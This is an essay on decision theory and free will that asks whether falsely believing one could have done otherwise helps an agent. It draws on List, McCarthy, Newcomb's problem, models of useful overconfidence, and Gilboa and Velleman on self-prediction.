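# Can a false belief that one could have done otherwise be useful?

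## What it means to believe one could have done otherwise

A computer program must take exactly one of two bills, a $5 or a $10. Its only goal is to have more money. It calculates how much it would have after taking each bill, compares the two amounts, and takes the $10. It does this every time, because its code and surroundings make any other choice impossible. It then writes to its memory, "I could have taken the $5."

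People often hold beliefs like that about themselves, and philosophers writing about free will have long argued over whether such beliefs are true. A separate question is whether they are useful, and in particular whether an agent can get better results by believing that it could have acted differently when it could not. That question involves decision theory, game theory, machine learning and psychology as well as philosophy. It is hard to answer without first settling what the belief is, because "could have" can mean several things, and the program's line is false on some of those meanings and plainly true on others.

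An agent's *self-model* is its representation of itself, including what it can do and what it will do. The line in the program's memory is part of its self-model if the program goes on to use it, for example to plan or to learn from past choices, but not if the program never reads it again. The line can be called a belief in a common sense of the word, which the philosopher Christian List (2024) follows in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where a belief is simply a representation of what things are like.

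*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) gives a formal version. Determinism holds if any two complete histories of the world that the laws permit and that match up to some time also match at all later times. In symbols, for any two permitted histories h and h′ and any time t, h<sub>t</sub> = h′<sub>t</sub> implies h = h′, where h<sub>t</sub> is the part of h up to time t.

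The example works as long as the program's make-up and circumstances determine what it does, even if the universe as a whole is not deterministic. There is a case for building decision-makers this way whether or not physics is deterministic. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that a good decision process should be deterministic because the same relevant facts should produce the same output regardless of place and time. The paper also notes the difficulty that such a process still has to consider actions it will not take.

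### Three beliefs about the $5

Before it chooses, the program may believe "I may take either bill." Afterwards it may believe "I could have taken the $5." This is a *belief in alternatives*, the belief that one could have taken an action one did not take. The program may also believe "had I taken the $5, I would have had $5." This is an *outcome counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

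These beliefs are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. Suppose the $5 bill is genuine and the program had no way of taking it. The outcome counterfactual is still true, because its truth depends on the bill and hardly at all on the program. Determinism doesn't make it false either. As List points out, we assess such conditionals by looking at the nearest imaginary world in which the "had I" clause holds, and it doesn't matter that determinism kept that world from becoming actual. Suppose instead that the program could have taken the $5 but has wrongly classed the bill as a forgery. Then its belief in alternatives is true, but its outcome counterfactual is false. "I may take either bill" differs from both beliefs because the program holds it while the comparison is still running and may drop it as soon as the comparison ends.

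So evidence that an agent profits from one of these beliefs is not yet evidence about the others.

### What "could have" can mean

List's account of "could" borrows from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in the 1970s that "can" always carries a tacit "in view of" clause. A can do B in view of X if A's doing B is logically consistent with the constraints in X. For example, a traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of their bank balance. Both statements are true. Likewise, the program's line is neither true nor false until someone specifies what to hold fixed.

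The line is false if we hold fixed the exact past and the laws of nature. Only one future was possible given those laws and that past, which included the program's code, its preference for money, and the two bills.

Dennett (1984), in *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise So What?*, argued that moral responsibility does not require a "could have" this strong. As Novy (2008) explains the argument in a *Handout* on the article, people ordinarily praise and blame without appealing to what was possible in the exact circumstances. Praise and blame do require the absence of what Dennett calls local fatalism, roughly a situation in which an agent's deliberating would make no difference to what happens, but determinism alone does not put anyone in that situation. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who was taking responsibility for his stand when he reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." The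 argument concerns responsibility, though, so choosing or learning might still depend on the strong belief even if blame does not.

On choosing, Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, is about as dismissive as Dennett. He grants that in one sense determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do, but he sets that sense aside as irrelevant to decision theory. He contrasts falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. Nothing the falling person thinks will change their direction, whereas the hiker's turn depends on what she believes and wants. In Schwarz's sense, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. The program choosing between two bills could therefore have taken the $5, because it would have done so if it had misread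 the ten as a one.

On an older and cruder version of this idea, the program could have taken the $5 if it would have done so had it wanted to, chosen to, or tried to. That makes it almost trivially true that the program could have taken the $5, since reversing its preference makes it take the smaller bill. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis, and many of them think it makes ability too easy to have. List describes a person with an obsession so deep that she can never try to do anything except one act. It may still be true that she would succeed at something else if she tried, yet few people would say that she could do it. He also repeats an argument that "she cannot do X" is not equivalent to "she would fail if she tried." If she does not try to do X, and cannot do X unless she tries, it follows that she cannot do X, but not that she would fail if she tried. He thinks a standing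 disposition to do otherwise is not enough either. A pianist who generally plays a sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition still has the disposition, but it does not help her there.

Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, defends the approach against its critics. One standard objection is that it leads to a regress. If "she could have done it" means "she would have done it if she had chosen to", one can ask whether she could have chosen to, and applying the same formula only raises the question again. Another objection comes from J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who tries to hole an easy putt and misses, although she could have holed it. In Schlosser's revised account, the action depends on the agent's intention, the intention depends on the agent's reasons, and the conditional is sufficient but not necessary for ability. If one is willing to attribute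 intentions and reasons to so simple a device, the program satisfies this account. It is equipped to take a $5 bill, and what it takes depends on which amount it computes to be larger.

"I could have taken the $5" might also be a statement about information. It may mean only that, before the program finished comparing the bills, its information did not rule out taking the $5. Similarly, "For all we know, the burglar can be brown-haired or black-haired" credits the burglar with no special powers. On this reading, the line is true if the program had no forecast of its own behaviour. But the line is false on this reading too if the program's self-model already contained "I always take the larger amount" and the program had combined that with the sight of the two bills. Oddly, this means that the more the program can predict about its own behaviour, the fewer things it "could" have done.

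List proposes that the relevant possibilities lie at the level at which we describe agents. We describe a person by what she believes, what she wants and what is in front of her, and a great many physical states fit any such description. List models this with a many-to-one map σ from physical states to agent-level states. An action is possible for the agent at time t if some physically permitted history has the same agent-level past as the actual history up to t and then contains that action. The two histories need not share a physical past. Agent-level histories can therefore branch even if determinism holds and physical histories never do.

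A variant of the program shows how this could happen. Suppose the code takes the $5 whenever the last three digits of an internal clock read 000, and nobody has yet run it at such a moment. Each physical run has exactly one possible outcome. But the description "prefers more money, sees a five and a ten" leaves out the clock, so it fits both runs that end with the $10 and runs that would end with the $5. At that level of description, the variant could have taken the $5. The original program could not, hardware faults aside, because every copy that fits the description takes the $10, so its line is false on List's reading. List's paper on AI gives another reason to deny that the program had alternatives. List thinks we should not credit a system with free will unless the talk of choice explains something that a plainer description leaves out. A chess computer looks like an agent weighing moves,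 but it can be described equally well as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next, and a device that picks the larger of two bills is simpler than a chess computer.

For people, List expects the opposite verdict, because our best theories of human behaviour describe people as having several options. He even claims that decision theory presupposes free will. But in the clock variant, taking the $5 would be a fluke, which is not much of an alternative. List answers by separating what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. For example, Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. This answer works better for Luther than for the clock variant, where nothing in the agent-level description would make sense of taking the $5. List also concedes that a psychology in which the agent-level state always fixed the action would refute his account. And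 he anticipates the complaint that he has defined free will into existence by relying on the behavioural sciences' limited view of us. He replies that beliefs and desires are absent from physics too, yet few people doubt that they are real.

Even if that dispute is left open, a deterministic agent may believe that it could have done otherwise without believing anything false. List quotes the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, who hold that such an entity cannot have free will as people typically understand it, yet may "rightly and firmly believe" in its own. They can hold both views because they define free will as an ability to violate physics, but the exercise of free will as choosing between options. Anyone who claims that a *false* belief of this kind is useful therefore needs to show that the agent holds the belief in a sense that makes it false. People who report that they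 "could have done otherwise" seldom specify which sense they mean.

### Believing and supposing

Perhaps the program does not need to believe any of this. To compare the bills, it has to represent taking the $5 and ending up with $5, but it can do that by supposing that it takes the $5. A *supposition* is a claim one treats as true within a piece of reasoning without believing it, as when a mathematician supposes there is a largest prime number to prove there is none.

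The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, built an account of free will along these lines. In his notation Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent does a in situation s. The theory of Result gives a consequence for every action and does not specify which action occurs, so on its own it is non-deterministic. McCarthy then adds a formula for choosing, which comes to this:

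Choose(a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, s) = a<sub>1</sub> if the agent prefers Result(a<sub>1</sub>, s) to Result(a<sub>2</sub>, s), and a<sub>2</sub> otherwise.

McCarthy's branching theory becomes deterministic when it includes the statement that the agent does whatever Choose selects. His example is "greedy John", who can have $2 million or $1 million, prefers more wealth to less, and provably takes the $2 million. Apart from the larger sums, John is in the same position as the program with the two bills. A deterministic mechanism uses the branching theory to compute its choice. McCarthy adds that the situations in the theory are entries in an approximate space that the agent uses for deciding, not full states of the world. An entry pairing "take the $5" with "have $5" can be perfectly accurate, and using it does not commit the program to believing that the world might have gone that way.

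McCarthy also observes that whether a system considers alternatives depends on its structure and not just its behaviour. One tic-tac-toe program can work out the consequences of each move while another looks up each position in a table, and the two can play identically. Similarly, a program with the stored rule "given a $5 bill and a $10 bill, take the $10" would take the right bill without considering the $5. Good choices are therefore poor evidence that an agent believes in alternatives, or even supposes them.

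Decision theorists have a formula for scoring options by supposition. A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and preferences into a choice, and in causal decision theory, as Schwarz presents it, the rule is to pick the option X with the highest expected utility

EU(X) = Σ<sub>O</sub> U(O) · Cr(O \ X).

U(O) is the value of an outcome O, and Cr(O \ X) is the agent's degree of belief in O supposing it were to choose X. If value is measured in dollars, the program scores the two bills at 10 and 5. The sum doesn't include the program's probability of taking the $5, so that probability could be zero without changing the scores.

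Other decision rules do have trouble with actions of probability zero. Evidential decision theory replaces the supposition with ordinary conditional probability, Cr(O and X) divided by Cr(X). A program that is certain to take the $10, and knows it, gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point with a choice between the same two bills. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers the obvious fix, which is to make the agent uncertain about its own action, and finds it unsatisfactory. With this fix, the program can complete its calculation only because its self-model is less accurate than it could be, which is the sort of benefit a defender of useful error would want to find. But an agent with a better decision rule would not need the inaccuracy. Supposition has its own difficulties, because something has to determine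 what else to suppose along with taking the $5, and there is even a proof that a program of this kind can reason its way into taking the $5.

An agent may do well while falsely believing that it could have acted otherwise, yet the belief may not contribute to its success. The agent may succeed because it compares options, or because it also holds true beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Does the false belief itself help, or does the benefit come from something that an agent with an accurate self-model could also have?

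## When a false belief can beat a true one

For a large class of decisions, a false belief cannot help at all. Suppose an agent must pick one act from a fixed list, and its utility u(a, s) depends on the act a and the state of the world s. Let P be the true probabilities of the states and Q the probabilities that the agent believes. Let a<sub>P</sub> be the act with the highest expected utility according to P, and a<sub>Q</sub> the act with the highest expected utility according to Q. Then

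Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) · u(a<sub>Q</sub>, s) ≤ Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) · u(a<sub>P</sub>, s).

The left side is what the agent gets on average by acting on Q, and the right side is what it would have got by acting on the truth. The inequality holds because a<sub>P</sub> by definition gives the largest sum of any act on the list, and a<sub>Q</sub> is also on the list. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) contains the same argument, with losses in place of utilities.

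The "true probabilities" here are those that the agent's information supports, or roughly how often each state occurs across all the cases that look the same to the agent. In this sense, they make sense even if determinism holds and only one future is possible. The result holds only on average, so someone who is wrongly certain of rain may still be the only person with an umbrella when an unlikely shower arrives.

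The result is closely related to the theory of scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting the true probabilities. Grading a forecast by the payoff of the act that someone relying on it would choose always gives a proper rule. Conversely, every proper rule arises from some decision problem in this way. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) includes a proof of this converse and credits the equivalence to work such as Savage's from 1971.

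A false belief does no harm, though, if the agent would have chosen the same act anyway. The program that always takes a $10 bill over a $5 bill can't get more than $10 by believing that it could have taken the $5, but it needn't get less. How much harm an error does depends on the choices an agent faces, so Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right way for an agent to measure inaccuracy depends on the decisions it expects to make.

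The proof assumes that the belief matters only by affecting which act the agent chooses, that the agent correctly picks the best act given its beliefs, and that nothing it learns from this choice matters later. These assumptions often fail. A belief may change how well the agent performs or how others treat it. It may make up for a bad decision rule or another false belief. Or it may lead the agent to discover something it would otherwise have missed.

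### Confidence that raises performance

In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) model a lawyer who accepts or declines each of a long series of cases. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth nothing, and each case has a cost between 0 and 1 that he knows in advance. He accepts a case if he thinks his chance of winning is at least as large as the cost. In the baseline, confidence has no effect on his performance, so overconfidence only makes him accept some cases he should have declined.

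The result changes if nerves affect his chances of winning. In one version of the model, the lawyer remembers a single past case as he starts a new one, and remembering a loss makes him perform worse. Suppose his chance of winning is 50% if he remembers a win and 30% if he remembers a loss. If wins make up a fraction φ of the cases he can remember, his overall chance is 0.3 + 0.2φ. If his memory is accurate, φ equals his true rate of winning, so φ = 0.3 + 0.2φ, and he wins 37.5% of his cases.

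Now suppose that he dismisses one loss in three as a freak result and forgets it. He ends up winning 40% of his cases. For every 40 wins he has 60 losses, of which he remembers 40, so he believes that he wins half the time. If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, his average payoff per case offered rises from about 0.070 to 0.075. He now loses money on cases that cost between 0.4 and 0.5, but he gains more than that by winning more of the others.

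Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias of this kind always beats an accurate memory in the long run, provided that confidence raises performance. Intuitively, a slight overestimate leads the lawyer to make mistakes only about borderline cases, where mistakes do little harm, but it improves his performance in every case he takes. This argument only works for small biases. If the lawyer forgot nearly all his losses, he would accept nearly every case, win about half of them, and pay an average cost of about a half, which would leave him with almost nothing.

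The benefit may come from the lawyer's forgiving memory rather than his false belief. Suppose he has the same memory but knows that he wins 40% of the time. He is just as calm in court, and he now declines the cases that cost more than 0.4. His average payoff is 0.08, which is higher than either of the others.

| Memory | Belief about his chance of winning | True chance | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
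| Accurate | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.070 |
| Forgets one loss in three | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Forgets one loss in three | 40% | 40% | 0.080 |

Compte and Postlewaite agree that the benefit comes from the selective memory, and that the overconfident forecast has no value of its own. They doubt, however, that people can have one without the other, because a lawyer who tries to correct his forecast may start remembering his losses again. Their conjecture is plausible, but the model does not establish it. They also consider a variant in which confidence depends directly on the forecast, which is probably the clearest case of a false belief beating a true one. The false forecast itself improves performance in this variant, so an agent that insisted on an accurate forecast would lose some of the benefit.

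The assumption that people's memory of their past record affects their performance is also less certain than the mathematics. Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which stress or a low mood made people do worse at various tasks, but they say only about half of this work supports the specific link to past experience.

### Errors that offset each other

Consider a student who can practise for an exam that carries a prize worth 10. Practising means a loss of 2 for her but raises her chance of the prize by 0.3, so it is worth 3 to her and leaves her 1 better off on average. She thinks it would raise her chance by only 0.1, so she values it at 1, less than the 2 she would lose, and doesn't practise.

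She failed the exam last year, and she knew too little then to have passed. Suppose she comes to believe that she could have passed. This false belief in alternatives makes her more hopeful about practice, so she now thinks practice would raise her chance of passing by 0.4. She values practice at 4, does it, and gains 1 on average.

The false belief did make her better off, but she would have gained just as much from the true estimate of 0.3, which also makes practice look worthwhile. The false belief only cancelled an earlier mistake, and it might not do so again. If practice cost 3.5, the estimate of 0.4 would lead her to practise at an average loss of 0.5, whereas with the true estimate she would stay at home.

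The false estimate can help if the fault is in how the student decides. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) studies people who give extra weight to the present. When such a person is about to make an effort, she multiplies the later reward by a factor β less than 1. Suppose the student's β is 0.6. With the true estimate, she values practice at 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8, which is less than the cost of 2. With the false estimate of 0.4, she values it at 2.4, which is more than the cost.

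| Estimated rise in her chance | Apparent net gain, no extra weight on the present | Apparent net gain, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 0.3 (true) | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

She practises only when the apparent gain is positive, and whenever she practises her true average gain is 1. So the false estimate beats the true one in the right-hand column. The best false estimate in this model is the true figure divided by β, which is 0.5 here. She would then practise whenever the cost was below 3, which is exactly when practising is worthwhile. If β is 1, the false estimate has no advantage. A student with a stronger will could therefore do as well without the error, and so could a student who made a binding promise the day before.

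But calling β a fault means siding with the earlier self, who wants the later self to work. Bénabou and Tirole judge the outcome from that standpoint. Someone who thinks the tired student on the day has just as much authority about what is good for her might not agree that the false belief helped her.

It is also harder to acquire a helpful false belief than to describe one. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can make themselves more likely to forget bad news, but that they know they do this. Say that a person gets bad news about her ability with probability 1 − q, and that she remembers bad news with probability λ. If she can remember no bad news, the probability that there really was none is

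r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

If half of all news is bad and she forgets all of it, r is one half, so she learns nothing from her clean record and cannot get the full benefit of good news when she receives it. Whether forgetting is worthwhile depends on the tasks she faces. Bénabou and Tirole show that she does better with an honest memory if all effort costs up to some high level are equally likely, but that forgetting can help if high costs are rare enough and her will is weak enough. They also show that she may get stuck in denial when honesty would serve her better. For a pass-fail exam, a student may do better to underrate herself, since she is then less likely to coast.

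### Beliefs that affect other people or later learning

Bénabou and Tirole mention another reason for thinking well of oneself, which is that people may find it easier to convince others they have a quality if they believe it themselves. A job candidate who overrates his own ability might get a job that a more realistic candidate would not. The less accurate belief does better here because the interviewer responds to the candidate's confidence. A realistic candidate who could fake the same confidence would do just as well, so the advantage depends on people being bad at faking it. A false belief can also deter an opponent who knows that the agent will act on it.

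A false belief can also help by leading to a useful experiment. Suppose a visitor has ten evenings in a town. Every meal at one restaurant is worth 5. At a second restaurant, there is a 40% chance that every meal is worth 10 and a 60% chance that every meal is worth nothing. If the visitor thinks only about tonight, he compares 5 with an expected value of 4, goes to the first restaurant every evening, and ends up with 50. If he wrongly put the chance of good meals at 60%, he would try the second restaurant and then know where to eat on the other nine evenings. His average total would be 4 + 9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) = 67.

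But a visitor with the right probability and a bit of foresight would make the same calculation and try the new restaurant too. If the "acts" are plans for all ten evenings, the baseline applies again. The optimist did better only than a visitor who had an accurate belief but ignored the value of information. Optimism also doesn't reliably speed up learning. Compte and Postlewaite point out that, while the lawyer's beliefs are still settling, a biased memory may shorten or lengthen the time he spends far from the truth, depending on whether he started out too pessimistic or too optimistic.

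### Newcomb's problem

It is easy to say which of the student's estimates was wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether the decision rule in Newcomb's problem has a flaw that a false belief would make up for.

An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

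Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, applies both evidential and causal decision theory to this choice. The evidential rule uses probabilities conditional on the act, and taking one box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Under the causal rule, the agent merely supposes each act, and her choice doesn't affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. If she thinks the million is there with probability p, then taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both, and agents like her receive $11,000 on average.

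Suppose a causal decision theorist mistakenly thinks that her choice fills the box. She believes that taking one box would put the million there with probability 0.99, and that taking both would do so with probability 0.01. Her rule then gives the same expected payoffs as the evidential rule, so she takes one box and gets $990,000 on average. An evidential decision theorist gets the same amount without being wrong about what causes what.

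Defenders of the evidential rule can say that the false belief corrects a bad rule, and point to the money she gains from it. Defenders of the causal rule answer that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, since anyone who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind once the boxes are in place. The value of the false belief depends on when she learns the truth. She would lose $979,000 on average if she learned it before the prediction and the predictor took this into account, but she would gain $1,000 if she learned it afterwards, when the predictor could no longer respond.

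The payoffs in this one problem don't settle which rule is better in general, because each rule has awkward cases. Kocurek, who favours the causal rule, describes an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Under the evidential rule, one should avoid smoking because it is evidence of the lesion, even though avoiding it does nothing to prevent cancer. The causal rule runs into trouble when Death has predicted which city a person will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The more confident she is that she will stay, the better leaving looks, and vice versa, so she never reaches a stable answer.

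Under a newer rule, functional decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced each possible choice. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the same procedure, but she smokes in the lesion case. As Kocurek explains, critics object that she would also take one box if both boxes were transparent and she could see the million, knowingly giving up $1,000.

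A causal decision theorist may even have a reason to take one box that doesn't depend on a false belief. If the predictor makes its prediction by running a simulation of her, she is right to be unsure whether she is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider the case where she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the simulation. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to add $1 million and a 50% chance of merely costing her $1,000, so its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

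Cooper and colleagues also ask how much adjusting the agent's beliefs about where she is can achieve while keeping the causal rule. They find beliefs that make the best advance policy compatible with the causal rule in a wide range of problems, including ones with less accurate predictors. But in some cases, other parts of the world respond to the agent's policy in sudden jumps, and no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work there. So using beliefs to make up for a rule has limits, even if the beliefs don't have to be true.

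### What it takes for a false belief to last

A false belief that is useful now may not last. It can be stable in three senses, and may be stable in one but not another.

A belief is *stable against evidence* if nothing the agent observes while acting on it contradicts it. The woman who thinks that her choice fills the box has such a belief. When she takes one box, she nearly always finds the million. If she sometimes took both, she would usually find the opaque one empty, as she expected. She would discover her mistake only if she looked inside before choosing or found out how the predictor works. The lawyer's belief is less clearly stable. His forecast of 50% matches the record he remembers, but he saw all the losses that he later explained away, and a written list of his cases would expose the mistake.

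A belief is *stable against rivals* if those who hold it do at least as well as competitors without it, so stability depends on who the competitors are. The overconfident lawyer does better than a lawyer with an accurate memory and an accurate forecast, but worse than one who has the same selective memory and knows his true chances. That last rival might never appear. Compte and Postlewaite describe an evolutionary model by Waldman (1994) in which the fittest individuals neither dislike effort nor overrate their ability. A population with both traits can still persist if only one trait can change at a time, because an individual who loses just the overconfidence will put in too little effort, and one who loses just the dislike of effort will put in too much.

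A belief or decision rule is *stable under self-inspection* if an agent would keep it after examining how the agent itself works. Compte and Postlewaite give the example of someone who sets his watch ahead so as not to be late. This may work once or twice, but he soon remembers what he did and subtracts the extra minutes. They think the lawyer's bias is more durable because he never chose it and because a lost case is easier to explain away than a wrong watch. He could know that he forgets some of his losses and still be overconfident if he underestimated how many, but not if he knew exactly how his memory worked and corrected his forecast to match.

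The student's belief that she could have passed last year is vulnerable in the same way. If she looked into why she had become so hopeful about practice, she might realise the belief was false. If she then worked out the true estimate of 0.3, she would still practise, provided she gave the prize its full weight, but if she went back to her old estimate of 0.1, she would stop practising and lose the gain.

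## Arguments that choosing requires treating every option as open

The student could lose her gain by learning too much about herself. The economist and decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has argued that everyone who chooses rationally faces a similar problem. To choose, a person must treat several acts as possible, yet she often knows herself well enough to tell which one she will perform. If Gilboa is right, she must set some of this self-knowledge aside even to order a coffee.

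### Gilboa's argument from self-knowledge

The argument started from a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. In Gary Drescher's (2009) version, from the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays a dollar more. But suppose the players are rational and exactly alike, so they are bound to make the same move. Then the only possible results are $99 each and $1 each, which looks like a reason to cooperate.

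In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa (1993) argued that this example is a problem for theorists whether or not they accept the case for cooperating, because it suggests that the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision may be inconsistent. He advised theorists not to assume that a player knows her own choice.

A choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows the difficulty. In standard models of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. Suppose a woman is choosing between the two bills and knows that she is rational.

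1. She prefers the $10, and she knows that she takes whatever she prefers.
2. So she knows that she will take the $10.
3. So her information leaves open no world in which she takes the $5.
4. But to choose the $10 because it is better, she has to compare it with what happens in worlds where she takes the $5.

If someone choosing between bills concludes that she will take a particular one, she rules out the worlds in which she takes a different one, and she needs those worlds to compare the bills. Put this way, the difficulty is avoidable, because she can't reach that conclusion until she has worked out which bill she prefers, and by then she has finished comparing them. The difficulty is serious only if she can learn what she will do without comparing the bills first.

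Gilboa later described how people do learn what they will choose. In a 2007 passage, which List (2024) quotes in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, he explains that a rational person looks for regularities in data, including her own past choices. Gilboa knows that he will prefer coffee to tea, and that he prefers not jumping out of the window to jumping. He can't sensibly ignore such facts, because he needs to know how good his memory is and how well he keeps his New Year's resolutions, and because his own habits help him predict other people's. So rationality requires him both to learn what he tends to choose and to consider worlds in which he chooses something else. He concludes that "we often need to consider as possible worlds that we know are impossible." On this view, free will is an illusion that rational choice requires, and Gilboa titled a 2008 paper *Free Will: A Rational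 Illusion*.

Predicting other people causes no such trouble. In the textbook chapter *Free Will and Determinism*, Gilboa (2013) remarks that we can safely predict that someone will pick up a $100 bill from the sidewalk within five days, whether or not people have free will. The forecaster has no decision to make about the bill.

The contradiction depends on what it means to "consider as possible". If it means believing that one might really do something, then someone who knows he won't jump cannot consider jumping. But if it means working out what would happen if he jumped, he can do that while knowing that he won't. Realizing that he would break his legs is a large part of why he doesn't jump. List objects on different grounds, using his distinction between what is possible for an agent and what is rational for it. He never drinks alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he won't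 order a beer in a bar, but he insists that he still could.

Agents may still have a good practical reason to leave forecasts of their own behaviour out when they compare options. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) describes Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Her partner tells her that she will go to bed, and because she believes him, she does, although she would otherwise have stayed up. If reading would have given her a better evening, the forecast left her worse off, but it also came true, so the outcome gives her no evidence against it. An agent that relies on such forecasts instead of comparing its options can keep making the same bad choice without ever seeing a forecast fail. Some designs for self-reasoning programs guard against this with a rule that stops the program from proving what it will do before it has chosen.

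Such a rule keeps a true conclusion out of the agent's reasoning without requiring her to believe a false one, just as a judge can disregard an inadmissible confession without believing that the defendant never confessed. Gilboa's argument therefore gives an agent a reason to set aside some of what she knows about herself, but no reason to believe something false.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

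In 1977, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a stricter separation, under which a decision model should assign no probabilities to the acts the agent is now choosing among. As Fernandes explains, Isaac Levi drew on Spohn to argue that a deliberating agent cannot properly have any degree of belief about what she will decide. Theorists usually measure degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept, but a bet on one's own act can change the act.

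Suppose the woman with the two bills can buy a ticket that pays $20 if she takes the $5. She would certainly take the $10 without the ticket, but she should be willing to pay up to $15 for it, because with it she can take the $5 and collect $25 in all. The price she would pay therefore doesn't measure how likely she was to take the $5 without the ticket.

Fernandes replies that this only shows that the usual way of measuring degrees of belief fails here. A person can judge how likely she is to do something from how committed she feels, and can use that estimate to make other plans before she has decided. Tamsin, who is leaning towards going to bed, might already turn off the heating downstairs. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz both argued against Levi on this point in 2002, and Alan Hájek has since agreed with them. The size of the bet also matters, because a ticket that pays only $1 leaves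 the $10 as the better bill and so wouldn't disturb the choice.

Spohn's principle is also hard to follow in some problems. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, shows that on a standard version of causal decision theory the value of an act x can be written as

U(x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> Pr(y) · U(x | y),

where Pr(y) is the agent's probability that she will choose y, and U(x | y) is the value of x on the assumption that she does choose y. With the two bills, the $5 is worth $5 whichever bill she ends up taking, so the probabilities of her acts make no difference and she can ignore them.

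They do make a difference in the earlier example of Death, who waits wherever he has predicted that she will be. Say that Death is right 99% of the time, that surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, and that she stays at home with probability p. Then

U(stay) = 0.01p + 0.99(1 − p) = 0.99 − 0.98p

U(leave) = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

If she is 80% sure that she will stay, staying is worth about 0.21 and leaving about 0.79. She cannot obey Spohn's principle by thinking only about where Death is, because the probability that Death is waiting at home is 0.01 + 0.98p, where p is her probability of staying. Any opinion about where Death is therefore commits her to an opinion about whether she will stay. Here an agent with no beliefs about her own act would lack information that bears on the choice.

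Levi also had a weaker condition, which lets an agent assign probabilities to her own acts but not be certain of them. An act counts as an option for her only if her beliefs do not rule it out. Fernandes thinks that this kind of ignorance is the most promising explanation of why people feel free as they deliberate. Tamsin feels that she might go either way partly because her beliefs rule out neither choice, and in that sense of "might" she is right. Some philosophers add that this ignorance persists without any effort to maintain it, because someone predicting her own decision can't take account of the effect that making the prediction will have.

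How much an agent needs to be ignorant of her choice depends on how she represents "if I take the $5, I get $5". *Material conditionals*, the simplest conditionals in logic, are true whenever their "if" part is false. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* argues that an account of deliberation needs no other kind. They work well as long as the agent has not ruled out taking the $5. Once she is certain that she won't take it, however, "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars" is true as well, and the conditionals no longer help her compare her options. She therefore has to stay ignorant of her choice until she has made it, unless she uses conditionals that say what would happen if she took the $5, as in causal decision theory.

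### Predictions that make themselves true

David Velleman thought that people would still be free to decide even if they knew all their own motives. Fernandes illustrates his account with Tamsin, who is nearly balanced between going to bed and reading her book. On this account, people want to know what they are doing as they do it, so Tamsin is inclined to do whatever she expects to do, and this inclination is enough to tip her. Whether she came to believe that she would go to bed or that she would read, her belief would make itself true, so Velleman argued that she may adopt whichever belief she likes. He called this *epistemic freedom*, and he held that to decide is to adopt such a belief.

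He applied this even to an agent whose evidence proves what she will do. For example, a doctor telling a nurse where to take a patient may know, from what he knows about himself and the hospital, that the patient will end up on the second floor. But he knows that the nurse will follow whatever he says, so he would have been right even if he had said the third floor. Joyce and Jenann Ismael hold a similar view, on which believing that one has decided on something is the decision, much as saying "I promise" is making the promise.

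Velleman did think that people confuse being entitled to predict either act with its being possible, in the strong sense, for them to perform either. But this confusion plays no part in how Tamsin decides. Even if she discovered it, each of her two predictions would still be self-fulfilling.

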